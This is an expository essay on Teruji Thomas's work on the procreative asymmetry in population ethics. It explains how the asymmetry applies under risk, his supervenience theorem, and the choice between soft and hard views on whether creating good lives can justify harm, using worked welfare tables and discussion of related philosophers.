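# Teruji Thomas on the procreative asymmetry, uncertainty and the long-term future

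## What is the procreative asymmetry, and why does uncertainty make it hard to apply?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live, who they will be, and how well their lives will go. Many people who think about such choices believe that it would be wrong to have a child who was bound to be miserable, but that a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by staying childless. Philosophers call the view behind these beliefs the procreative asymmetry, or just the Asymmetry. According to Frick's *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), Jan Narveson first discussed it in 1967 and Jeff McMahan named it in 1981.

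People who make choices about having children, or about the future of humanity, can't be certain of the outcome. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2019) tries to work out how someone who accepts the Asymmetry should choose under such uncertainty, and what follows for human extinction. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued this working paper in October 2019. It contains four theories of the Asymmetry, which Thomas (2022) reduced to two in the version published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. The institute recommends the journal version for most purposes, but the working paper has extra material on cyclic choice (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) and on "hard" views, which do not let the creation of good lives justify harm to people who exist anyway.

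### Totalism and the Asymmetry

Thomas starts from two possible futures. In the Good Future, 10²⁰ people live flourishing lives. In the Extinct Future, there are no future people. The figure of 10²⁰ is illustrative but in line with published estimates of how many people there could be.

Totalism is the view that we ought to maximise expected total welfare, counting every life that would exist. Replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of the Extinct Future with a one-in-a-billion chance of the Good Future is worth, in expectation, 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹¹ good lives, or a hundred billion. If future lives are roughly as good as present ones, then for a Totalist this tiny shift in the odds would justify wiping out all the welfare of the roughly eight billion people alive today, or even ten times that much welfare.

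The Asymmetry blocks this reasoning at its root. It applies to a pairwise choice, one with only two options, where one option creates no one, the other creates some additional people, and nobody who exists anyway is better or worse off. It has two clauses:

1. We ought not to create people whose lives would certainly be bad.
2. We may create people whose lives would certainly be good, but we need not.

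So if the only options are the Good Future and the Extinct Future, either is permissible. This is a claim about what we ought to do, and it is weaker than some other versions of the asymmetry. In Frick's version, there is no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living. Thomas denies only that we are required to do so, which leaves open the possibility that a world with more good lives is better.

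The usual explanation for the asymmetry appeals to complaints. In a September 2019 talk on the paper, Thomas put it in terms of victims. If we create someone who we know will have a bad life, that person is our victim and has a complaint about what we did, but if we decline to create someone who would have had a good life, there is no victim and so no complaint. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, traces this explanation to Derek Parfit and borrows the phrase "no ghostly complaints" for it from Abelard Podgorski.

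The intuition also appeals to people who reject it. Frick quotes John Broome, who argued against it for almost fifteen years and still found it attractive. Broome illustrates its influence with road safety. Safer roads save lives, and the people saved will have descendants whose combined well-being is far greater than that of the people saved. Yet when we judge what road safety is worth, we routinely leave out the descendants' well-being.

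Thomas asks only what we ought to do as far as impartial beneficence goes, meaning a concern for people's welfare that gives no one special weight. Every "ought" in the paper carries that restriction. Thomas leaves aside other possible grounds for preferring the Good Future, such as the value of humanity's continuing, and for resisting Totalism, such as the rights of people now alive. The view that we must preserve humanity for the sake of its art and science is therefore consistent with the paper's claims.

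Even within those limits, the Asymmetry leaves most choices undecided. Thornley points out in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* that it gives no guidance where we could create more than one person, or where creating someone would help or hurt people who already exist. Both of its clauses also include the word "certainly", so they don't cover uncertain outcomes. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025) observe in *Population ethics under risk* that population ethicists have, with some important exceptions, paid less attention to uncertain prospects, although most public policy choices involve them. Totalists can use expected value to assess such prospects, but Thomas knew of no worked-out view that combined the Asymmetry with a plausible treatment of risk.

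### The Harm Minimization View

The best-known attempt to build a full theory around the Asymmetry is the Harm Minimization View. Thomas cites McDermott's *Utility and population* (1982) as an early source, and Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* gives a detailed modern statement. The view uses welfare levels, which are numbers for how good each whole life is for the person living it, with zero dividing good lives from bad. The harm to a person in a given option is the amount by which their welfare falls short of the highest level they would have under any available option, counting non-existence as zero. On this view, we should choose the option with the smallest total harm to the people who exist in it.

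In Meacham's first example, the same two people exist in both outcomes, and either each gets 10 or one gets 15 and the other gets 0. The equal outcome leaves one person 5 below their peak and the unequal outcome leaves the other 10 below, so we should choose the equal one. A Totalist would agree, since total welfare is 20 in the equal outcome and 15 in the unequal one. When the same people exist in every option, their peaks add up to a fixed sum, so minimising the total shortfall also maximises total welfare. The two theories can disagree only when the options contain different people.

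Case 1 in the working paper shows how they differ. Adam exists at level 0 whatever happens. Act 1 creates no one else, Act 2 creates Eve at −1, and Act 3 creates Eve at 1. If the choice is between Acts 1 and 2, Act 2 does Eve one unit of harm, because she could have had zero by not existing. Act 1 harms no one, so we ought to choose it, as the Asymmetry requires. If the choice is between Acts 1 and 3, Eve is as well off as she could be under Act 3. She is in a sense worse off under Act 1, but the view counts harms only to people who exist in the option being assessed, and she does not exist in that one. Neither act therefore contains any harm, and either is permissible, which also agrees with the Asymmetry.

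Some philosophers think it makes no sense to compare a life with non-existence in this way. Meacham holds that others have adequately answered this objection. Thornley also reports Joe Horton's way of avoiding the problem, which is to treat having a bad life, when one need not have existed, as a ground for complaint in its own right.

Cases where a good life could have been better are more damaging. McDermott (2019), in *Harms and objections*, concedes that the Harm Minimization View forbids us to create happy people when another choice would have left some of them happier and others worse off, and proposes a revised theory to avoid this. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, argues that revision will not be enough. Campbell proves that any theory on which an act that harms nobody is permissible, at least where we are not choosing between different people to create, has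 at least one of four unwelcome results, and counts the theories in Thomas's 2022 paper among them. Such a theory sometimes permits creating only bad lives when we could have created only good ones, or requires giving a person a worse life to avoid giving them a bad one that we could have improved, or permits unlimited extra harm, or leaves us in situations where every option is wrong. The proof needs three options, so it does not apply to choices between two. But it suggests that some of the trouble lies in the complaint-based idea itself, not just in one formulation of it.

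The Harm Minimization View also has trouble with pairwise choices. In Case 10, we can either create no one or create Eve and Cain at level 10 and Abel at −1. The only harm is Abel's one unit, so the view requires creating no one. It gives no weight to the good lives, so the verdict would be the same if a million people at level 10 were created alongside Abel. If humanity continues, some future people will surely have bad lives, so the view favours extinction, however many good lives there would also be.

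Meacham knows of this objection but is not much moved by it. Meacham suggests that talk of extinction stirs up feelings about the right to have children and the worth of the species, which have nothing to do with welfare. To set these aside, Meacham imagines a deity who can add two people to a flourishing world, one extremely well off and the other with a life just barely not worth living. Meacham no longer finds it wrong for the deity to decline. That may be right for one pair of people. Thomas accepts that outside considerations might count in favour of humanity's survival, but doubts that they are strong enough here. The harm could include trillions of bad lives, and the good lives, though possibly far more numerous, count for nothing against it.

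Meacham also replies that nobody who has a child knows that the child's life will be bad. Having a child is therefore a gamble, and whether it is permissible depends on how the theory handles risk.

### Adding risk

The obvious way to handle risk is to minimise expected harm, which is the sum of the harm in each possible state of the world weighted by that state's probability. Thomas tests this approach with Case 4, in which we can create Eve or create no one. If we create her, a coin toss determines how well her life goes. If the coin lands heads or tails, she gets 100, an excellent life. If it lands on its edge, which is extremely unlikely, she gets −1, a slightly bad life.

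If *p* is the chance of the edge, creating Eve carries an expected harm of *p* × 1, which is tiny but more than zero, while not creating her carries none. The rule therefore forbids creating her, although her expected welfare is 100 − 101*p*, just under 100. Raising the 100 to a million would make no difference, because a good life never reduces the harm. Any child might turn out to have a bad life, so the rule forbids having children in general, a position known as anti-natalism. Thomas finds this radical and unwanted. McDermott's own brief proposal was slightly different. It measures the harm in each state against the person's *expected* welfare under the alternative. It also forbids creating Eve, because her alternative is non-existence, with an expected welfare of zero, and on the edge she still falls one unit short of that.

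Meacham suggests, in passing, measuring harm by expected welfare throughout. On this approach, a person suffers harm when another option would have given them higher expected welfare. Creating Eve in Case 4 then does her no harm, which is the right result. But the approach must also account for the chance that she never exists. If non-existence counts as zero, then *not* creating her leaves her expected welfare nearly 100 below its maximum, and we seem to have a duty to create her. In effect, this treats everyone who might exist as part of one fixed population. Minimising harm in a fixed population is the same as maximising total welfare, so the approach again leads to Totalism.

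Case 5 is designed to show that we can't satisfactorily stop the slide by ignoring any shortfall for people who are certain not to exist.

| | Adam | Eve, on heads or tails | Eve, on the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Act 2 | 10 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Act 3 | 15 | does not exist | 15 |

With the exemption in place, we may choose Act 2 over Act 1, as the Asymmetry requires. But under Act 3 Eve has a tiny chance of existing, so the exemption does not cover her. Her expected welfare under Act 3 is close to zero, almost 10 less than under Act 1. That loss outweighs Adam's gain of 5, so we may not choose Act 3 over Act 1. It is hard to believe both verdicts, because Act 3 differs from Act 2 only in that Adam is better off and Eve has a slim chance of a good life, and neither change seems like a reason to forbid it.

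We should not replace this calculation with one that compares Eve's expected welfare *given that she exists*. That comparison would favour Act 3 over Act 1, since she gets 15 if she exists under Act 3 and only 10 under Act 1, but it gives the wrong answer in Case 6. There, Act 1 creates Eve for certain, at −10, while Act 2 creates her only if the coin lands on its edge, and then at −11. Given that she exists, she does better under Act 1, so the comparison favours a guaranteed bad life over almost certainly no life. The Asymmetry's ban on creating bad lives firmly favours Act 2.

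Thomas then states directly how the Asymmetry should apply under risk, instead of revising the notion of harm further. His Expectational Asymmetry covers the same pairwise choices as before, between creating no one and creating some additional people, with no effect on anyone else. We ought not to create the additional people if each has negative expected welfare. If each has positive expected welfare, we may create them but need not. So in Case 4, we may create Eve but need not.

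The principle avoids the puzzle about non-existence because it depends only on whether a person's expected welfare is above or below zero. Counting non-existence as zero multiplies this figure by the person's chance of existing, which doesn't change its sign. Thomas tentatively endorses the principle as roughly right, and allows that a better version might give extra weight to the risk of a bad life.

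It is also narrow, and does not settle Case 10, where Abel's life is certain to be bad and the other two are good, although Thomas goes on to argue that Cases 4 and 10 must receive the same verdict. Nor does it settle the one-in-a-billion gamble on the Good Future, because that gamble would make the people now alive worse off.

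## How can a risky choice be reduced to one without risk?

The Expectational Asymmetry settles only a narrow range of choices. To settle the others, Thomas looks for what he calls supervenience principles, which are rules for when two choices are so alike that we must decide them in the same way. We can then apply a verdict about a simple choice to a complicated one. The principles compare choices with the same number of options, listed in order. Two choices are decided in the same way if each option in one is permissible if and only if the option in the same position in the other is permissible.

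The working paper proposes three such principles. None of them mentions the Asymmetry, and Totalists can accept all three.

### The three principles

Personwise Supervenience requires us to decide two choices in the same way if they look the same from each person's point of view. This means that each person has the same probability in both choices of facing any given combination of welfare levels across the options, such as 10 under the first option and 6 under the second. Non-existence counts as a possible level. In the table below, a fair coin determines the outcomes of two choices, one between A and B and the other between C and D.

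| | Adam, heads | Adam, tails | Eve, heads | Eve, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

In the choice between A and B, Adam has a 50% chance of facing 10 under A and 6 under B, and a 50% chance of facing 0 under A and 3 under B. He has the same chances in the choice between C and D, but with heads and tails swapped. Nothing changes for Eve. So if we ought to choose A over B, we ought to choose C over D. The principle does not cover a choice between A and D, where Adam would face new combinations (10 and 3, or 0 and 6).

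Under Statewise Supervenience, we must decide two choices in the same way if, in each possible state of the world (here heads and tails), the same number of people face each combination of levels in both choices.

| | Adam, heads | Adam, tails | Eve, heads | Eve, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Q | 7 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

On heads, one person gets 10 under P and 7 under Q, and another gets 2 under P and 4 under Q. The choice between R and S is the same except that Adam and Eve swap places on heads. The principle requires the same verdict in both choices. This is a form of impartiality, because the verdict depends on how many people a choice affects in a given way, not on who they are.

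Scale Invariance allows us to clone everyone. Suppose that Adam is the only person who might exist, and that he faces these outcomes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 0 |
| Second option | 5 | does not exist |

If we add Eve, whose welfare matches Adam's under each option in each state, we must decide the enlarged choice the same way as the original. The same holds for a thousand clones.

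### The Supervenience Theorem

Thomas's Supervenience Theorem proves that if a way of choosing satisfies all three principles, its verdicts in risk-free choices are enough to determine its verdicts in all other choices. Its verdicts in one-person choices, where only one person might exist, are also enough on their own to determine all the others.

The proof starts by turning an arbitrary choice into a one-person choice. Suppose that *N* people might exist.

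1. Split each state into equally likely versions, one for every possible way of shuffling the *N* people, but leave the outcomes alone for now. Nobody's probabilities change, so Personwise Supervenience guarantees the same verdict.
2. In each version, reassign the outcomes according to the shuffle. Each state still contains the same number of people facing each combination, so Statewise Supervenience guarantees the same verdict. Everyone now has an equal chance of being in anyone's position.
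3. People now have identical prospects, but they don't have their good and bad luck in the same states. Rearrange each person's outcomes across the states until everyone's luck coincides. Personwise Supervenience allows this too.
4. Everyone is now a clone of everyone else, so Scale Invariance lets us remove all but one of them.

The person who remains is equally likely to be anyone in the original choice. If state *s* has probability Pr(*s*), this person gets what a given individual gets in *s* with probability Pr(*s*)/*N*, whichever option we choose.

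To remove the risk as well, let *M* be the lowest common denominator of the states' probabilities. A single risk-free choice can then include *M* × Pr(*s*) copies of every person for each state *s*. Each copy has the welfare that person has in *s*. If the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, for example, the first state supplies one copy of each person and the second supplies three. Applying the four steps to these *M* × *N* people gives one person who has a probability of (*M* × Pr(*s*))/(*M* × *N*) = Pr(*s*)/*N* of being a given individual in state *s*. This is the same one-person choice as before, so the risky and risk-free choices must get the same verdict.

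In practice, one need not build the population each time. In a risk-free choice, Scale Invariance means that only the *proportion* of people who face each combination of levels can matter. In a risky choice, the corresponding quantity is the *expected number* of people who face each combination, divided by the number who might exist.

### Bad lives in a mostly good population

The theorem connects two verdicts from the previous section. The first is the pro-extinction verdict in Case 10, where the Harm Minimization View forbids creating two people at 10 and one at −1. The second is the anti-natalist verdict in Case 4, where minimising expected harm forbids creating Eve because of a tiny risk that her life will be slightly bad.

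Thomas's Case 11 connects risky choices with riskless ones. We can create either no one or Ann, Bea and Cat, whose welfare depends on which of three states obtains. Suppose the states are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

In every state, two people get 10 and one gets −1, just as in Case 10, so Statewise Supervenience requires the same verdict in both. But each person has a 2/3 chance of 10 and a 1/3 chance of −1. Personwise Supervenience therefore lets us swap this case for one in which all three get 10 together or −1 together, and Scale Invariance then reduces the three people to one. So creating two people at 10 and one at −1 must get the same verdict as creating a single person with a 2/3 chance of 10 and a 1/3 chance of −1. This person's expected welfare is (10 + 10 − 1)/3, or about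 6.3.

That choice has the structure of Case 4 with different numbers. With the numbers Thomas gives for Case 4, and a one-in-a-million chance that the coin lands on its edge, the risk-free counterpart is a choice about whether to create 999,999 people at 100 and one at −1. Someone who thinks we must not create this population because of the one bad life must also think we must not have a child who faces a one-in-a-million risk of a slightly bad life. The theorem requires us to accept both the pro-extinction verdict and the anti-natalist verdict or to reject both. It does not refute a person who accepts both, but most people find the anti-natalist verdict much harder to believe.

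If we reject both, as the Expectational Asymmetry does in Case 4, we get a principle about populations that Thomas calls the Group-Level Asymmetry. It applies when we can create no one or create some additional people, with no effect on anyone who exists anyway:

1. If the additional people would certainly have bad lives *on average*, we ought not to create them.
2. If they would certainly have good lives on average, we may create them but need not.

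The average matters because it equals the expected welfare of someone equally likely to be any of the additional people. Given the three principles, the Group-Level Asymmetry and the Expectational Asymmetry are equivalent, so adjusting one requires adjusting the other. For example, if we give extra weight to the risk that a child's life will be bad, we must also give extra weight to the worse-off members of a population.

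### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem only extends verdicts from risk-free choices to risky ones, so its results depend on the risk-free theory we start with. If we maximise total welfare in risk-free choices, we must maximise expected total welfare in risky ones, which is Totalism. If we minimise total harm in risk-free choices, we must minimise expected total harm in risky ones. Given the three principles, anyone who holds the Harm Minimization View in risk-free cases is committed to that rule, so its anti-natalism does not result from a clumsy treatment of risk. The principles also allow prioritarian theories, which give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is.

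In the 2019 talk, Thomas pointed out that someone who maximises average welfare in risk-free choices must, under risk, maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, which is not the same as expected average welfare. Suppose a population is equally likely to have one person with welfare 10 or nine people with welfare 0. The expected average is 5. But the expected total is 5 and the expected number of people is also 5, so the ratio is 1. The large-population construction also gives 1, because it puts all ten people into one world and takes their average welfare.

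The ratio rule conflicts with standard expected utility theory, in which mixing two options with the same third outcome, at the same odds, never reverses their ranking. One person at 10 has a higher average than nine people at 9. But if a fair coin decides whether we get the population we chose or a single person at 0, the ratio is 5 for the first option and 40.5/5 = 8.1 for the second, so the ranking reverses. Thomas's principles do not assume expected utility theory, which is useful because that theory requires transitive rankings and the Asymmetry tends to produce cycles.

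### Equality, fairness and population size

Egalitarians have a reason to reject Personwise Supervenience. In the first table above, A leaves Adam and Eve equally well off however the coin lands, whereas C always gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Someone who cares about equality might choose A over B, because A has higher expected welfare, but choose D over C. Personwise Supervenience rules this out. Thomas sets equality aside to study the kind of reasons that Totalism captures when the population is fixed, and does not claim that an egalitarian who chooses this way is mistaken. The same restriction applies to the earlier results that the Supervenience Theorem generalises. According to McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas's *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (2020), the rankings in those results are indifferent to both equality of prospects and equality of outcomes.

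Fairness raises a similar problem for Statewise Supervenience. In an example that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967, we can give a benefit to one of two people outright or toss a coin for it. Many people think that tossing the coin is fairer. Suppose that Alice gets the benefit outright under the first option, and that under the second she gets it on heads and Belinda gets it on tails. Statewise Supervenience lets us swap the two women on tails, which turns the first option into the coin toss and the second into the outright award to Alice. If we ought to toss the coin in the original choice, the principle implies that we ought to make the outright award in the swapped one, although the two choices differ only in the order of their options. The only consistent verdict is that we may do either. Thomas sets this example aside too, because he thinks it has little to do with the Asymmetry.

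A related example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, involves attitudes to risk.

| | Ann, first policy | Bob, first policy | Ann, second policy | Bob, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance | small benefit | large benefit | large benefit | small benefit |
| 1% chance | small benefit | nothing | nothing | small benefit |
| 98% chance | small benefit | nothing | small benefit | nothing |

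Ann might prefer the first policy because it guarantees her something. Bob, who will probably get nothing either way, might prefer it for its chance of a large benefit. Some theories of rational choice allow one person to have both preferences. But in every state the two policies produce the same pattern of benefits. Ann and Bob swap places in the two unlikely states, and in the third each of them gets the same under both policies. Statewise Supervenience therefore implies that we may choose either policy, even though both people prefer the first. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the best response is to deny that such preferences reflect what is in a person's best interest, though they accept that one could reasonably reject their argument. If a risk-averse version of the Expectational Asymmetry includes this kind of risk aversion, a policy can be better for each person by the theory's own one-person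 standard without being required for the group.

Variable-value views violate Scale Invariance. They behave like total utilitarianism for small populations and like average utilitarianism for large ones. On such a view, three people at 8 may be better than two people at 10, because their total is 24 rather than 20. But two million people at 10 may be better than three million at 8, because their average is higher. Thomas replies that Scale Invariance is plausible as a claim about reasons of beneficence, even if other reasons depend on population size.

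The disagreement may also matter less in practice. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved that when enough other people or animals exist regardless of what we do, average utilitarianism and related views rank options much as an additive theory would. An additive theory gives each life a value and adds up the values, so cloning everyone cannot change its rankings. How large this background population must be depends on the options, and Tarsney and Thomas are more tentative about variable-value views than about average utilitarianism.

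### Does it matter who would exist?

One doubt about Statewise Supervenience bears directly on the Asymmetry. It comes from comparing Thomas's Cases 7 and 16, which both involve a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Case 7, Act 1 | Eve at 1 | no one |
| Case 7, Act 2 | no one | Eve at 10 |
| Case 16, Act 1 | Ann at 1 | no one |
| Case 16, Act 2 | no one | Bea at 10 |

Statewise Supervenience requires the same verdict in Cases 7 and 16, because in both, one possible person has welfare 1 under Act 1 and doesn't exist under Act 2 if the coin lands heads, and one doesn't exist under Act 1 and has welfare 10 under Act 2 if it lands tails. In Case 7, Eve's expected welfare is 5 under Act 2 and 0.5 under Act 1, counting non-existence as zero, which may suggest that we ought to choose Act 2 for her sake. That reason isn't available in Case 16, where the two acts would create different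 people.

Thomas defends this by changing the names. He adds to Case 7 a second possible person, Eve′, whom neither act would create. He then uses "Ann" to refer to Eve if the coin lands heads and to Eve′ if it lands tails, and "Bea" to refer to the other one. On heads, Act 1 creates Eve, who is Ann, at 1. On tails, Act 2 creates Eve, who is Bea, at 10. The table for Case 7 is now the table for Case 16, although only the names have changed. Anyone who treats the cases differently must explain what is wrong with the new names.

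The argument draws on Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, which contends that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to them. *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, which Mahtani (2020) published later, gives the example of a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A whole dose is worth 10 to either of them and half a dose is worth 4. The doctor knows that Ms Smith has arrived first and that Ms Jones is running late, but has no idea which of them is Alice. The expected welfare of each patient is as follows:

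| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Giving the whole dose to the first arrival is better for both patients under one pair of names, but much worse for one of them under the other pair. Mahtani argues that no set of names has a special status. We can't insist on ordinary proper names, because we can coin a proper name for whoever fits a description. Choosing names that always pick out the same person doesn't help either. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to one man, but someone who doesn't know this must allow for states in which they refer to two different men. And if we choose the names that seem most relevant, we have already made a moral choice.

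Thomas admits that the renaming looks suspicious, and it may prove too much. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, considers a coin toss for a dose of medicine and names the winner Ms Lucky and the loser Ms Unlucky. Under those names, the toss looks like an outright award to Ms Lucky and no longer seems fair. Those who think the toss is fair must hold that "Alice" and "Belinda" matter here in a way that "Ms Lucky" and "Ms Unlucky" do not. They could say the same about Eve in Case 7, but they would still need to explain which names matter and why. Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk proposed another solution to Mahtani's puzzle in 2025, so the question is still disputed.

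### Limits of the theorem

Thomas proves the theorem for finitely many possible people and finitely many states. The restriction to finite populations avoids the well-known difficulties of comparing infinite ones. The reduction to risk-free choices also requires every probability to be a ratio of whole numbers, because the number of copies for each state must be whole. Thomas doubts that two plausible theories could agree about all cases with such probabilities and disagree about the rest, and notes that a continuity assumption could replace this requirement.

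The theorem also requires a single, precise probability for every state. This limitation is more serious for choices about the distant future, where we may have no good grounds for any exact figure. Thomas mentions that one could relax the requirement by using a set of probability assignments and permitting any option that would be permissible under at least one of them, but does not develop the idea.

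## When can creating good lives justify harm to others?

Under the Supervenience Theorem, what a theory implies about all risk-free choices determines what it implies about risky ones. Thomas therefore starts with risk-free choices between two options, then adds a rule for larger sets of options. Two cases distinguish the four theories in the working paper.

The first is Case 8, where every possible life is good.

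| | Eve | Eve′ |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | does not exist |
| Act 2 | does not exist | 10 |
| Act 3 | 10 | does not exist |

We clearly ought to choose Act 3 over Act 1, because it gives the same person a better life. It is less clear that we ought to choose Act 2 over Act 1, because Act 2 creates a different person. A wide view requires us to create the better-off person, while a narrow view permits either act.

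In Case 12, creating good lives has a cost for someone who exists anyway.

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | does not exist | does not exist |
| Act 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A hard view forbids Act 2 because it makes Adam worse off, and would forbid it no matter how many good lives it created. A soft view permits either act. A typical soft view permits us to create good lives even if this makes existing people worse off, as long as total welfare does not fall.

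The working paper has one theory for each combination of answers, and Thomas does not choose between the soft and hard views there. By 2022 he had taken a side, and in the abstract of the published version he announces "new arguments that creating additional good lives can justify (but not require) doing harm". The published version's two theories differ over cases like Case 8.

### Offsetting

A good life must carry some moral weight on these theories, but it must never create a duty to bring it about. Thomas borrows Joshua Gert's 2003 distinction between a reason's power to require an act and its power to justify one. Jeff McMahan has made a similar distinction in population ethics. Thomas expresses the idea arithmetically by letting one consideration offset another, which means it can weaken or cancel an opposing consideration but never outweigh it.

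Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of two considerations, positive if they favour an option and negative if they oppose it. Then "*a* offset by *b*" is:

- *a*, if both have the same sign;
- *a* + *b* or zero, whichever is larger, if *a* is positive and *b* is negative;
- *a* + *b* or zero, whichever is smaller, if *a* is negative and *b* is positive.

So 5 offset by −3 is 2, but 5 offset by −8 is 0, not −3. And 5 offset by 3 is still 5.

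To compare options *x* and *y*, we need three differences, each of which is a total under *x* minus a total under *y*. Let *n* be the difference in the welfare of necessary people, who exist under both options. Let *b* be the difference in the welfare of contingent people with bad lives, and *g* the difference in the welfare of contingent people with good lives. Contingent people exist under only one of the two options. The strength of the reasons for choosing *x* over *y* is then:

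- **Narrow, soft view:** (*n* + *b*) offset by *g*
- **Narrow, hard view:** *n* + (*b* offset by *g*)

We ought to choose *x* if the result is positive and *y* if it is negative. If it is zero, we may choose either. Without *g*, both formulas would reduce to the Harm Minimization View for two options.

In Case 12, with Act 1 as *x*, Adam is 1 better off under Act 1, so *n* is 1. There are no bad lives, so *b* is 0. Act 2 contains 18 units of welfare in new good lives, so *g* is −18. On the soft formula, 1 offset by −18 is 0, and we may choose either act. On the hard formula, *g* can only offset *b*, so Adam's complaint of 1 remains and we ought to choose Act 1. If Act 2 created only one person, at 0.5, then half a unit of Adam's complaint would remain even on the soft formula, and we ought to choose Act 1.

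In Case 10, creating Eve and Cain with welfare 10 each also means creating Abel with welfare −1. Both formulas permit either creating all three or not. Abel's life gives a reason of strength 1 against creating them, but the 20 units of welfare in the good lives cancel it. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), Thornley calls views that reject even this trade-off, including McDermott's, "very hard".

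The order in which we calculate can matter. Suppose that one act creates Eve at 5 and Cain at −1, while the other creates only Abel, at 5. If we first compare the good lives across the two options, Eve's and Abel's are equally good, so *g* is 0, nothing offsets Cain's bad life, and we ought to create Abel. If we instead first let good lives offset bad ones within each option, Eve's 5 offsets Cain's −1, and either act is permissible. Thomas finds the first verdict more plausible, though he knows of no earlier discussion of the question.

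### The case for soft views

Anyone who accepts the trade in Case 10 has a reason to accept the one in Case 12. If Eve's and Cain's good lives can justify creating Abel with a life at −1, it would be puzzling if they could not also justify a loss of 1 to Adam.

A defender of the hard view might say that Adam's position is different. A person equally likely to be Eve, Cain or Abel has good prospects, so the bad life is like losing a favourable bet, whereas Adam already exists and gains nothing from the new lives. But the supervenience principles let us convert Case 12 into a one-person gamble as well, giving a version of Thomas's Case 13.

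| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | Eve at 10 | no one | no one |
| Act 2 | Eve at 9 | Eve at 9 | Eve at 9 |

If heads has a probability of 1/3, the case matches Case 12 exactly, since one person in three there faces 10 or 9 and the other two face non-existence or 9. Eve's expected welfare, counting non-existence as zero, is about 3.3 under Act 1 and 9 under Act 2. Yet the hard view requires Act 1. If the coin lands heads, Eve exists under both acts, so in that state she is a necessary person who loses 1 under Act 2. On the hard view, her good life in the other states can't make up for that loss.

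The problem remains if we change the odds. If the chance of heads were one in a million, the hard formula would still give a reason of one millionth for Act 1 and nothing against it. We would have to choose Eve's almost certain non-existence over a guaranteed life at 9, to avoid a tiny risk that she gets 9 when she could have had 10. Melinda Roberts, whose work supplies one of the best arguments for hard views, thinks that either act is permissible in Case 13. Anyone who accepts both that verdict and the hard verdict in Case 12 must give up at least one of the three supervenience principles.

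### The case for hard views

In Roberts's argument, we can either feed a starving child or create an additional happy child. Most people think we ought to feed the starving child. Suppose food would raise this child's welfare by 50 and the new child would have a life at 60. On the soft formula, the 60 fully offsets the 50, leaving a reason of 0 to feed the starving child. We may then create the new child and let the other starve. On the hard formula, the reason to feed the starving child keeps its full strength of 50.

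Thomas concedes that this intuition has some force, but suspects that it draws on considerations he has set aside, such as the agent's power over the starving child. Since his "ought" covers only impartial beneficence, a soft view leaves room for other duties to the child. A drawback of this defence is that helping a starving child looks like a central case of beneficence. Thornley reports that many theories of this general kind imply that we ought to give an existing person a benefit rather than create a new person whose welfare would equal that benefit. Soft views do not imply this, but they never require us to create the new person either.

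The other main argument for hard views comes from the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Suppose that a billion people have lives at 100, and that we could reduce them all to 1 and create 200 billion more people at 1. The existing people would lose 99 billion units and the new lives would contain 200 billion, so a soft view permits the change. A hard view forbids it, as most people would wish. Thomas replies that intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion are notoriously murky. A soft view is also milder here than Totalism, which would require the change.

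These examples show that soft views have counterintuitive results, but they don't explain why good lives can justify bad lives but not losses to existing people. The argument from Case 13 challenges hard views more strongly, at least for people who accept the supervenience principles.

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) reaches a soft view by a similar route. Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons, which help make an act obligatory, from permitting reasons, which only help make it permissible. If we could save a stranger from a falling boulder only by losing our legs, we would have a strong requiring reason to save them, but losing our legs would give us a permitting reason not to. Pummer holds that the happiness in a possible person's life gives us a permitting reason to create that person, but never a requiring one.

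Pummer differs from Thomas about what counts against creating someone. In Thomas's formulas, suffering within a good life only lowers that life's welfare level. Pummer thinks it gives us a requiring reason not to create the person, even if the life is good overall. On his view, Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, would have a complaint about the six months. Her happiness gives us a permitting reason to create her, so Pummer avoids a general ban on having children. Campbell and Patrick Kaczmarek write that, as far as they know, only Thomas has built permitting reasons of this kind into a fully general theory.

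### The non-identity problem

Narrow views face the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Many choices that improve the lives of future people also change who those people will be, so nobody is worse off if we don't make the improvement. Pummer's example is a policy of cutting carbon emissions that would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now. The policy would also change when people conceive children, so after two centuries the population would consist of trillions of different people, with much better lives than the people who would otherwise have existed.

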